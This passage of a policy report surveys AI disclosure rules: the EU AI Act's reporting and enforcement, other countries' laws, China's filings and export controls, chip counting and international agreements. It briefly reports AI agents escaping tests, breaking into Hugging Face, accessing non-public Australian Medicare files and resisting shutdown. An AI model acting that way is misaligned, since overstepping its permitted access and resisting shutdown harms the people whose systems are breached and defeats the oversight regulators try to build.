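Most of the detail about a model goes into a technical file that the developer keeps and updates. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the file's contents, which include the model's architecture, training process, data, computing resources and energy use. The developer hands the file over only when the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, asks for it. National regulators have to request it through the AI Office.

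Developers of models with systemic risk have four further duties under the Act, listed in the Future of Life Institute's copy of *Article 55*. They must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise during development, report serious incidents "without undue delay", and protect both the model and the hardware that holds it.

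The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to compliance, sets specific deadlines where the Act refers only to "undue delay". A developer that follows the Code sends a first report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The deadline is five days for a serious cyber security breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

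Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires officials to keep the information they receive confidential, including trade secrets. The Commission and member states may share this information with regulators in countries with which they have confidentiality agreements, but the Act does not require them to.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The Commission can also demand access to a model to test it and, in serious cases, restrict it or order its withdrawal. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

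### What the Act leaves out

The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private company runs them. The official reasons, reproduced with the provision in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, are that national security remains the sole responsibility of member states and that international law is a better framework for the use of lethal force.

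The scope of the exclusion depends largely on the word "exclusively". If a company sells the same model to banks and to an army, it still has to notify the Commission about it. But the army's use of the model falls outside the Act, even if the army has modified it, so the Commission might not learn what the modified version can do or whether it has caused an accident. A model that a contractor trains only for an intelligence agency and never puts on the market would not appear in the notifications. These are probably the models a rival government would most like to know about.

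The scope of the exclusion is also unclear. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* notes that national security, which the Act excludes, is hard to distinguish from public security, which it covers. A system that watches for terrorists at a railway station could plausibly fall under either, and the government that runs it has an interest in classifying it as national security to avoid the Act's requirements.

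Another exclusion covers research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. It is hard to reconcile with the duty to assess risks from development. The Commission's guidelines address this by treating a model's lifecycle as starting with the large pre-training run, the long first stage of training that gives the model its general abilities. Everything the developer later builds on that run counts as the same model. A developer that has released one version would therefore struggle to claim that a more powerful, unreleased version from the same run is covered by the research exclusion.

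The guidelines are not legally binding, however, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. EU law is harder to apply to a model that a company never releases. In the Commission's view, internal use counts as placing a model on the market if it is essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects people's rights in the EU. A company that used a model only to speed up its own AI research could argue that this use meets neither condition, though the Commission might reply that the research ends up in products.

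### Developers, member states and Washington

Independent experts drafted the Code of Practice, and the Commission published it in July 2025. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported that Meta refused to sign, and that its head of global affairs complained that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta must still comply with the Act and show the Commission another adequate way of doing so, which could easily be more work.

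The Code goes further than the Act in at least one important respect, because it requires outside experts to test very capable models, with exceptions. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, has described this testing as an obligation under the Act, but CSIS points out that the Act's text does not require it. The requirement is therefore firmer for companies that signed the Code than for Meta, which did not.

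Member states disagreed over whether the rules for general-purpose models should be binding. In November 2023, late in the negotiations, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules and proposed codes of conduct with no penalties at first. France and Germany had young companies to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, which hoped to compete with American developers. The three governments eventually accepted binding duties, with the heaviest falling on the largest models. In July 2025 the heads of dozens of European companies, including Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the Act for two years. The EU has since postponed some duties on high-risk uses of AI, but the official text of July 2026 keeps the 1e25 threshold and the two-week deadline.

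The US mission to the EU also objected to the draft Code, writing to the Commission in the spring of 2025, and Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. He is partly right about the effect, since most companies above the Act's threshold are American. But the Act applies the same threshold to Mistral as to OpenAI, and the Commission has also questioned Chinese developers.

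### The first months of enforcement

For the first year the European Commission could not fine anyone, and the AI Office relied on what the Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" with developers. That position was clearly weak in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model proved unusually good at finding software flaws. The Commission held four or five meetings with Anthropic without getting access to the model, though OpenAI did offer access to one of its cyber models. The United Kingdom had no frontier AI law, yet The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported in May that only Britain's AI Security Institute had been able to test Mythos directly.

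The European Commission can now compel developers to give it access to their models. Rules in force since 10 August set out how developers must provide access, how the Commission chooses independent experts and how it protects confidential information, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. In September the Commission was still building secure environments in which to test models itself (etailment, *EU-Kommission*, 2026), so it seems to have gained the legal power before it had the equipment to use it.

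The European Commission sent its first binding requests for information in late August. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, counted more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the requests to more than 30 companies concerned copyright and missing summaries of training data. Another set, to recipients that the Commission did not name, asked about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The count of more than 30 is therefore not a reliable guide to how many companies had to answer questions about dangerous models. Ignoring a request or giving a misleading answer can itself lead to a fine.

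The EU's duty to report incidents is broader than California's, and OpenAI notified EU authorities of its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. The duty produced little beyond that notice because, as GovAI notes, the EU rules do not require an independent investigation or require companies to share what they learn with competitors.

On 9 November Virkkunen told journalists that companies had been reporting incidents, but that the Commission still lacked the full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. One reason, she said, was that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. The AI Office had just sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)).

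OpenAI's and Anthropic's answers reached the European Commission on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies.

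A formal case would test the research exclusion, because the incidents happened while the companies were testing their models. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. That argument is strongest for models that were already on sale in the EU. For an unreleased model, the Commission would probably have to rely on its own guidelines about when a model's lifecycle begins.

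Proceedings against two American companies could also bring retaliation from Washington, which may tempt the Commission to move slowly. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that civil society groups urged EU leaders in November to back full enforcement.

### South Korea and Japan

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its safety duties apply to AI systems trained with at least 1e26 FLOP that also meet conditions on how advanced they are and how seriously they could affect people. The developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents, and submit the results of this safety work to the science ministry. The developer does not have to announce a training run in advance.

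Few if any systems met the Korean law's threshold when it took effect, and Korean developers' models were well below it. Large foreign companies must appoint a representative in the country whom officials can question. The penalties are much smaller than Europe's. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000) and applies mainly to developers that ignore an order to correct a violation. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The Act excludes AI used solely for defence or national security.

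Japan's parliament passed a law to promote AI in May 2025. It directs companies to cooperate with government policy, and it lets the government study cases where AI has harmed people's rights and give companies guidance. It has no compute threshold and no penalties. Japanese officials expect companies to follow official advice even without penalties, and this has often worked with domestic companies that deal with the same ministries regularly. An American developer with a small office in Tokyo has less reason to worry about its standing with a ministry.

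### The United Kingdom, India and Russia

The British government founded what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023. The institute tests models before release by agreement with their developers. Its access to Mythos shows that a voluntary arrangement can give a government more access than a law does, at least before the law's enforcement powers take effect. Developers probably give the institute access because its staff's findings are useful to them. But the institute cannot require access, and a developer could withdraw as soon as the results became embarrassing.

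The Labour Party promised in 2024 to put binding rules on "the handful of companies" that develop the most powerful models. The government has repeatedly delayed the bill. British newspapers reported in 2025 that ministers wanted to align with the Trump administration, and a long dispute over copyright made any AI bill harder to pass. A strict law would also affect Google DeepMind, a major employer based in London, as well as companies in California.

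In March 2024, India's technology ministry advised platforms to get government permission before offering unreliable or under-tested models to the public. Start-ups and investors protested, a minister said the advice was meant for large platforms, and within two weeks the ministry replaced it with a version that left out the permission step. India's November 2025 guidelines rely on existing laws and voluntary measures. They propose a national database of AI incidents, with reporting encouraged but not required.

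Neither Russia's national AI strategy, revised in 2024, nor its voluntary code of ethics requires developers to declare training runs. The bank Sber and the internet company Yandex, the country's two best-known developers of language models, have signed the code. Russian companies have published some of their models and technical descriptions. Outsiders cannot learn from these what the armed forces or security services are training, but they cannot learn that about European governments or South Korea's from the disclosure laws there either.

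| Government | What developers must report | Compute threshold | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Planned or actual crossing of the threshold, serious incidents, and technical files on request | 1e25 FLOP | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| South Korea | Results of risk assessment and safety measures | 1e26 FLOP, with other conditions | 30 million won, after a grace period |
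| Japan | Nothing specific, but a general duty to cooperate | None | None |
| United Kingdom | Nothing specific to frontier models | None | None |
| India | Nothing specific to frontier models | None | None |

### The Medicare files

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent accessed non-public files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government in September.

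Australia hosts no frontier developer. Its government had considered mandatory safeguards for high-risk AI, but the national AI plan of December 2025 relied on existing laws and a new safety institute. Those laws mostly put the duty to report on the victim. Under the privacy law, for example, an organisation that holds personal data must notify the regulator and the people affected when a breach is likely to cause serious harm. That works if the organisation notices the breach, but when the intruder is another company's AI agent, the best evidence may be in that company's overseas logs.

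American law would not have ensured that Australia learned of the intrusion, since even California's incident reports go to a state office. Australia therefore depended on OpenAI to find the intrusion and choose to disclose it.

A European-style duty would have shortened only part of the delay. If the incident counted as a serious cyber security breach, the Code's five-day limit would have required a first report by 5 September, even if OpenAI had not discovered the intrusion until 31 August. The duty would not have shortened the weeks between June and August, because a company cannot report an intrusion it has not discovered. Shortening that period would take better monitoring by the developer, or the more reliable tracing of agents that GovAI recommends.

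Ziosi expects many governments to want reports when models cause serious harm within their borders. The EU and South Korea make reporting a condition of selling in their markets, and a country without a frontier AI industry could do the same. But smaller markets have less leverage. Australia has about 28 million people, compared with about 450 million in the EU. A developer might accept a small market's reporting rule if it resembled one it already followed elsewhere, but would be more likely to leave over an unusual one. Smaller countries may therefore do best to copy European deadlines and definitions closely.

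### Is it easier to regulate foreigners?

Governments would benefit from imposing reporting duties mainly on foreign companies, because they would gain the information while other countries' industries bore the costs and the risk of lost secrets. The European record partly fits this pattern. The EU adopted the strictest duty while hosting few of the companies it affects, and the strongest resistance among member states came from governments with promising developers of their own. South Korea chose a threshold that its own companies did not reach.

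Foreign ownership of frontier models does not alone explain why governments adopt disclosure duties. Almost all the frontier models used in Japan, India and Australia are foreign, yet none of these countries has adopted such duties. India withdrew its demand for permission within two weeks, even though the demand was aimed at large platforms. These governments want investment and early access to the best models, and some fear a quarrel with Washington. The EU has the same worries, but its market would be much harder for developers to give up.

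The American cases are a stronger objection because the 2023 federal order applied mainly to American companies. California then regulated an industry based largely within its own borders, where losing a company would also mean losing jobs and tax revenue, and New York and Illinois passed similar laws. A government that hosts developers has its own reason to want reports, because it can follow up by questioning their staff and inspecting their offices. Opposition there was also more local, and California's legislators softened their bill before passing it.

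Governments seem to accept a reporting duty more readily when the developers are foreign-owned, but foreign ownership is neither necessary nor sufficient. The size of the market and the consequences of offending Washington appear to matter at least as much. Governments have been more consistent in protecting their own secrets. The EU and South Korea both made commercial developers report but exempted AI used only for defence or national security.

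## How has China responded?

Chinese companies must register a generative AI service with the government before offering it to the public. Because this duty depends on the service's audience, it covers hundreds of chatbots but can miss a powerful model that a developer keeps to itself. No published Chinese rule appears to require advance notice of a large training run. In October 2026 the government proposed a threshold based on training computation, but it would apply to exports of AI technology. Beijing speaks in favour of cooperating with foreign governments on AI risks but guards most of the information that a declaration would contain.

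### What companies file

Several rules require AI developers to report to the state. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, administers the two that matter most for chatbots.

| Duty | What triggers it | What the government receives |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing (since 2022) | A public service that could influence opinion or mobilise people | Type of algorithm, its use and the company's own assessment |
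| Generative AI registration (since 2023) | A generative service with the same potential influence | Security assessment, user agreement, data-labelling rules, blocked keywords and test questions |
| Ethics registration (since 2023) | Research on certain influential or highly autonomous systems | Notice that an ethics committee and outside experts approved the project |
| Cyber incident report (since November 2025) | Serious harm to a network or its data | First report within four hours for most network operators |
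| Export registration (since October 2026) | Export of a listed AI technology | Exporter, recipient, destination, technology, use and expected value |

Companies submit the algorithm filing within ten working days of starting the service. Registering a generative model happens before launch and takes longer, because provincial officials test the service themselves and then send the file to Beijing. According to guides that Chinese compliance consultants write for applicants, the registration form also covers the sources and size of the training data and the computing resources used for training. The CAC may therefore learn roughly how much computing power went into a public model, but only after training, and the amount does not affect whether the company has to register.

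The tests mostly cover content. A 2024 technical standard, which later became a national standard, requires a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords. Assessors ask the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of its answers must avoid 31 listed risks, beginning with violations of "core socialist values". The 2024 document also told companies to watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but it set no tests for these abilities.

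Samm Sacks, a researcher at the American think tank New America, says in the opinion article *ما لم يفهمه الغرب عن سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي في الصين* (2026) that the government's main aim in these reviews is to check that models follow its censorship rules. The standard supports her reading.

The Cyberspace Administration of China had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024 and 611 by November 2025. By then, local offices had also recorded 306 applications built on models that were already registered. Most of these services and applications are far less capable than frontier systems.

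### Training and internal use

The 2023 measures on generative AI exclude organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China. A company could therefore train its most capable model, use it for its own research and never register it. Once a service is public, inspectors can demand an explanation of its training data and algorithm.

The ethics rules apply earlier, during research. They cover models that could mobilise public opinion, and highly autonomous decision systems used where safety or health is at risk. A frontier model could well fall into one of these categories, but that depends on its intended use. Neither the size of the training run nor a dangerous ability found in testing is enough by itself to bring a model under the rules.

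Chinese officials probably know more than they learn from these filings. Large data centres need an energy review before construction, so the state knows where much of the country's computing power is. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 also obliges organisations to support state intelligence work. A Chinese developer would therefore find it hard to refuse an official who asked about a training run, even though it has no standing duty to report one.

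The rule on cyber incidents is strict but was not written with AI developers in mind. A company generally has four hours to make a first report of a network breach that costs it more than 5 million yuan (about $700,000), while California allows 15 days for most critical safety incidents. But the duty to report falls on whoever operates the damaged network. If a developer's AI agent escaped from a test and broke into another company's network, that company would clearly have to report the damage, but the developer might not have to.

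### Frameworks and planned laws

China's official guidance covers dangerous capabilities much more fully than its binding rules do. The national cyber security standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 and a second version in 2025, both as guidance without penalties. The second version discusses systems that escape human control and models that spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026) reports that officials are now turning such principles into rules for AI agents, including one that keeps decisions with the user.

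According to *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026), a third version followed in September 2026 and extends to agents and open-source models. Mills writes that it "mandates" controls. That would be a large change from the first two versions, and the claim needs better evidence. Sacks describes the third version as a response to recent incidents, such as agents that resisted being shut down. She also describes a CAC-linked report on frontier risks, published the same month, that calls for evaluations before release and discusses catastrophic loss of control over superintelligent AI.

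Other steps are less ambitious. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, provides for state support of AI research and computing infrastructure and for stronger risk monitoring, but it doesn't require developers to report anything new. In July 2026 authorities began work on a safety benchmark for large models. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) links the benchmark to problems such as data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed voluntary commitments to test their models for dangers and to be more open about safety. An industry alliance organised the pledge, which carries no penalties.

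A real reporting duty may come from the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency. On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, a senior official there, said it was speeding up legislation to supervise AI throughout a model's life, from data and computing power to use. According to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI*, he said developers and operators should disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. The plan also includes transition periods and trial zones where companies can make mistakes. SBS's *중, '통제 불능' 우려 확산에 AI 규제 강화* cites Bloomberg's interpretation that Beijing is seeking a balance while recognising that AI could escape control or be used in cyber attacks. Wang's reported remarks did not specify who would receive the disclosures or set a compute threshold.

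### A compute threshold for exports

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to a catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. The announcement, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (MOFCOM, 2026), also required exporters to register any export of the listed technologies from that day until the new catalogue takes effect.

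According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), China's proposed rules would require an export licence for a model's core technology if the model was trained with at least 1e26 operations, had at least two trillion parameters, or ranked in the world's top ten on some measure such as performance, usage or safety. The 2023 American order and California's SB 53 use the same compute threshold. No released Chinese model had reached it by 20 October. Epoch AI estimates that the largest Chinese runs used about 2e25 operations, a fifth of the proposed Chinese threshold but twice the EU's.

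The parameter test has more immediate effect. Four Chinese models already exceeded two trillion parameters, including Moonshot's Kimi K3. Many Chinese developers use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only a small part of the model processes each token, so training takes much less computation than the model's size suggests. For example, if a model with two trillion parameters used only 50 billion per token and trained on 40 trillion tokens, the formula from the first section, applied to the active parameters, would give 6 × 5e10 × 4e13 = 1.2e25 FLOP. The model would meet China's parameter test with about an eighth of the computation set by its compute test.

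The draft also has separate tests for training data. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*, an analysis by a Beijing law firm (Jincheng Tongda & Neal, 2026), explains that companies could not export a model provided as a service if it was trained on China's "core data". They would need a licence for one trained on "important data", unless the data were legally available to the public, or made up no more than 0.1% of the total and the model met other conditions. Regulators define important data broadly, as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety.

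According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the draft's proposed bans also cover AI that generates malicious code and evades detection, if it exceeds specified performance levels and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. An exporter would have to measure its technology against those levels. The duty would apply only to transfers abroad, so a developer that builds such a system for domestic use would not have to register it under this rule.

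China's Ministry of Commerce says it wants to keep AI safe and under human control and to prevent misuse by hostile groups. Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying the revision of China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports is routine and not aimed at any particular country. The ministry says registration is meant to help it understand demand for exports and prevent risks, according to IT Home's *商务部回应* (2026).

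Analysts quoted in *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from the Chinese state-run Global Times, put more weight on keeping core technology at home. ChinaTalk also sees protecting intellectual property as a main purpose, and thinks the government is collecting data before it decides what to license. It found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with interim registration. Consultant Ryan Etzcorn calls the proposal "more than routine maintenance" in The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

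The public comment period ended on 15 November. On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the catalogue changes as a proposal.

### Secrecy law and foreign inspectors

The draft export controls would affect how closely a foreign government could examine a Chinese model. Xinhua reports that letting foreigners use a restricted model through an app or a programming interface would not count as exporting the technology. A British or American testing institute could therefore query such a model over the internet without anyone needing a licence. Installing the model on the institute's own computers would count as an export. The controls would cover weights, key checkpoints, source code and designs, the materials a thorough inspector would most want to see.

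The ministry promises automatic licences for models whose weights the developer publishes. Technology already in the public domain is exempt, so foreigners can examine many of China's best models more freely than they can examine America's closed ones. But published weights reveal little about the training data, the number of chips used or the next training run.

Other Chinese laws restrict what companies and their staff may tell foreigners:

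- The State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, can cover economic and scientific information if its disclosure would harm national security. It also protects "work secrets", which are less sensitive but could hinder a government body's work if they leaked.
- The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement bodies without official approval. Sending "important data" abroad requires a security assessment by the CAC.
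- Rules on software flaws, also from 2021, require makers of network products to tell the industry ministry about a flaw within two days. They forbid passing an unpublished flaw to any foreign organisation other than the product's maker.

The rules on software flaws matter more now that AI models can find them in large numbers. Báo Mới reports that at his November briefing, Wang called on countries to share vulnerabilities and build confidence in each other's AI systems. But a Chinese laboratory would probably break Chinese law if, on its own, it sent an American testing institute an unpublished flaw in a third company's software.

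None of these laws would prevent the Chinese government from making a declaration, since it decides what counts as secret and can authorise the release. They matter most for verification, because an inspector needs engineers to answer unexpected questions, and an engineer who cannot tell whether the number of chips in a building is a state secret has good reason to stay silent. The laws could also complicate European enforcement if a Chinese developer argued that it needed Beijing's approval before sending the AI Office a technical file.

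### What a count of chips would reveal

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. A Chinese declaration of computing power would therefore show Washington how well its restrictions work.

Even the size and dates of one run could indicate where a developer got its computing power. Suppose a Chinese developer declared a run of 2e25 FLOP that lasted 90 days. At the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, the run would have needed about 6,400 chips of the H100 class, which companies may sell to China only with an American licence. It would have needed about 43,000 H20s, a much slower chip that Nvidia designed to comply with American rules. If the developer had bought only 10,000 H20s, and had no licensed faster chips or large supply of Chinese ones, the declaration would suggest that it had used smuggled chips, chips stockpiled before the restrictions,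 or rented machines abroad.

China probably has much to hide. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024. The range is so wide that an accurate figure would be very useful to American officials. In November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed on X that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. The United States bars the export of these chips to China. DePue's claim is one person's research and does not prove smuggling, because the companies could have used the chips in another country.

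Beijing might reasonably expect disclosing either a high or a low number to hurt China. A high number would help those in Washington who want tighter controls. A low number would show American officials that the controls were working and how many usable chips Huawei and other domestic suppliers could make.

Individual developers have been more open when disclosure suited them. In December 2024 DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, using about 2.8 million chip-hours. That is more detail than the European Commission's notification requires. The figures made DeepSeek look impressive for achieving so much with so little computing power, and Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with the American rules then in force. DeepSeek did not publish a full inventory of its chips, which would have been far more sensitive.

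### The controls of November 2026

American officials tightened the restrictions on 16 November 2026, as Trump began a trip to China. The new rule covers remote access, in which Chinese companies rent chips located in other countries. Singh cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

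A company now needs an American licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that will give Chinese customers more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the limit equals about 750 H100s. At 40% utilisation, that many chips would take just over two years to complete the 2e25 run in the example. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements.

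The rule requires data centres to investigate who owns or controls their customers. Those already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. Days earlier, Malaysia's trade minister had said that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use. The United States may therefore learn much about China's overseas computing from third parties, regardless of what Beijing agrees to declare. Chips inside China would be harder to count this way.

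Beijing opposed the rule on 17 November and said it would take countermeasures if Washington went ahead. Two days later Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. In its official account of the meeting, China called for more coordination on AI safety risks and keeping the technology under human control, but did not mention the chip restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Beijing evidently did not want the dispute to end its talks with Washington on AI incidents, which have not required China to declare any chips.

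### The questioning of Nvidia

China's treatment of Nvidia in 2025 shows how it may react to foreign chips that can report on their own use. In May American lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to be able to confirm their location. In mid-July Washington told Nvidia it could resume selling its H20 chip to China. On 31 July the CAC summoned the company to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20 and submit evidence. The regulator cited the American lawmakers' demands and claims by American experts that Nvidia already had mature technology for tracking chips and switching them off remotely.

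Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and its security chief then wrote that building in kill switches would be a gift to hackers. The CAC published no evidence of a tracking function in the H20. Its suspicion became a little easier to understand in August, when Reuters reported that American officials had hidden tracking devices in the packaging of some server shipments, and sometimes in the servers, to catch illegal diversion to China. Reuters did not report any devices inside the chips.

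Chinese officials also had an economic motive. According to news reports that summer and autumn, they had discouraged companies from buying the H20 and later told large companies to stop ordering another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D. Both decisions helped Huawei and other domestic suppliers. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the dispute was about security, because a security warning and a policy of buying Chinese chips would have looked much the same to them.

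The dispute was over a measure that the United States would have imposed alone to enforce restrictions China considers illegitimate. It is good evidence that Beijing would reject an American tracking function in chips it had bought, but much weaker evidence of how it would respond to a device that both countries had designed and could inspect. Verification methods that do not require trusting the chipmaker might avoid part of the objection, but they would not remove the worry about revealing how many chips China has.

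### Official positions and scholars' proposals

China has presented itself as a supporter of international AI governance since at least October 2023, when it announced its Global AI Governance Initiative. The initiative says countries have equal rights to develop AI, and it opposes exclusive groups and obstacles to other countries' technological progress. Officials have since also warned about loss of control. Wang said at his November briefing that no company, industry or country could solve AI safety alone.

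China has also backed a new World AI Cooperation Organization. Its purposes, as quoted in karlof1's *Not Quite the Three Laws of Robotics, but at Least a Start*, include widening access to AI and working together on risks, but not disclosing training runs. The Commerce Ministry promises easier export terms for work among the organization's members, so joining may bring access to Chinese technology.

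In September 2026 China rejected calls to slow the development of AI. This is consistent with its support for AI governance, which officials describe as safety standards, access and cooperation between equals. Wang said that China would continue to encourage open AI development under its five-year plan to 2030. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former American official, argues that cooperation is harder because China is behind the United States but close enough to believe it can catch up. On that view, Beijing could see a slowdown as an attempt to keep China behind.

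Some prominent Chinese scientists have gone much further than their government. In October 2023, Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, and his colleague Zhang Ya-Qin signed a statement with Western scientists that called for mandatory registration of models above a certain capability level and government monitoring of large data centres. In September 2024, they signed another in Venice that proposed research into ways for states to check developers' safety claims, including claims about models in other countries. Chinese officials listen to both men, but neither statement was an offer by the Chinese government.

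Other scholars focus on making existing agreements work. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua told The Straits Times that a key measure of success would be whether the two leaders' earlier agreements became working arrangements. Paul Triolo, an American consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. The NDRC's planned legislation could give China such a system. Its drafters could also require notice of large training runs at little extra cost to companies, but no official has said they will.

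## What have governments agreed to tell one another?

No published agreement requires one government to tell another about a training run. Governments have agreed to compare testing methods and discuss risks, and the United States and China have agreed to warn each other of serious incidents. Almost all of these arrangements are voluntary, and none gives a government the right to check what another has told it. Close allies may share more through their intelligence services, but they have no known duty to do so.

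### Bletchley and Seoul

In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. The declaration acknowledged that frontier models could cause catastrophic harm and encouraged developers to offer "context-appropriate transparency" about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities. It did not commit governments to report anything to one another. The summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, a regular review of research. About 30 governments nominate members of its advisory panel, but the review relies on published evidence, so a government can take part without revealing anything new.

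At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent that their testing institutes would cooperate. The institutes could share information about models' capabilities, limitations and risks, and about safety incidents. China attended the summit but did not sign the ministers' statement.

Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, voluntarily committed at Seoul to publish safety frameworks. If details were too sensitive to publish, the companies would share them with "trusted actors", such as their home governments. The sensitive information would therefore mostly stay in each company's home country, even though the commitments were international.

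### The G7 questionnaire

The G7 has the closest thing to an international reporting scheme for AI developers, which the OECD has run since February 2025. Developers fill in a questionnaire about how they follow the G7's 2023 code of conduct, including how they assess risks, protect their models and handle incidents. The OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations took part in the first round, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and several Japanese companies.

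The OECD does not audit the answers, and companies can decline to take part. The questions cover general practices rather than particular training runs. Because anyone can read the replies, including officials in Beijing, companies have strong reason to leave out anything a rival could use.

### Cooperation among testing institutes

The British and American AI safety institutes signed a memorandum in April 2024 and then jointly tested two frontier models before release, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Both governments therefore learned at about the same time what the models could do. This is probably the best published example of governments sharing such information, but the memorandum is not binding and the tests needed the companies' consent.

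A wider network of institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China is not a member. Members have run joint exercises, mainly to find out why different institutes get different results from the same test. They can compare methods on a model that is already public without handing over secrets. In December 2025 the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

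### A treaty and two UN bodies

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Parties must report periodically to a conference of all the parties on what they have done to carry out the treaty. They must also exchange "relevant and useful information" about AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, including risks that arise in research.

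The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence comes closer than any other treaty to requiring states to disclose information about AI to one another. However, parties exchange information only "as appropriate", so each can decide that a training run does not qualify. The treaty does not apply to national defence, lets parties exempt activities that protect national security, and provides for no inspections. The United States signed it under Biden but has not ratified it, and China has not joined.

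In August 2025, the United Nations created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel, which is separate from the Scientific Advisory Board cited earlier, summarises existing research and covers only non-military AI. It cannot demand information from governments or companies.

The dialogue is a conference, first held in the summer of 2026. Six months of consultations beforehand drew more than 1,500 written submissions, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help for countries to develop and use AI, while most other groups put safety first. Many governments evidently come to the UN more to gain access to AI than to learn what others are training.

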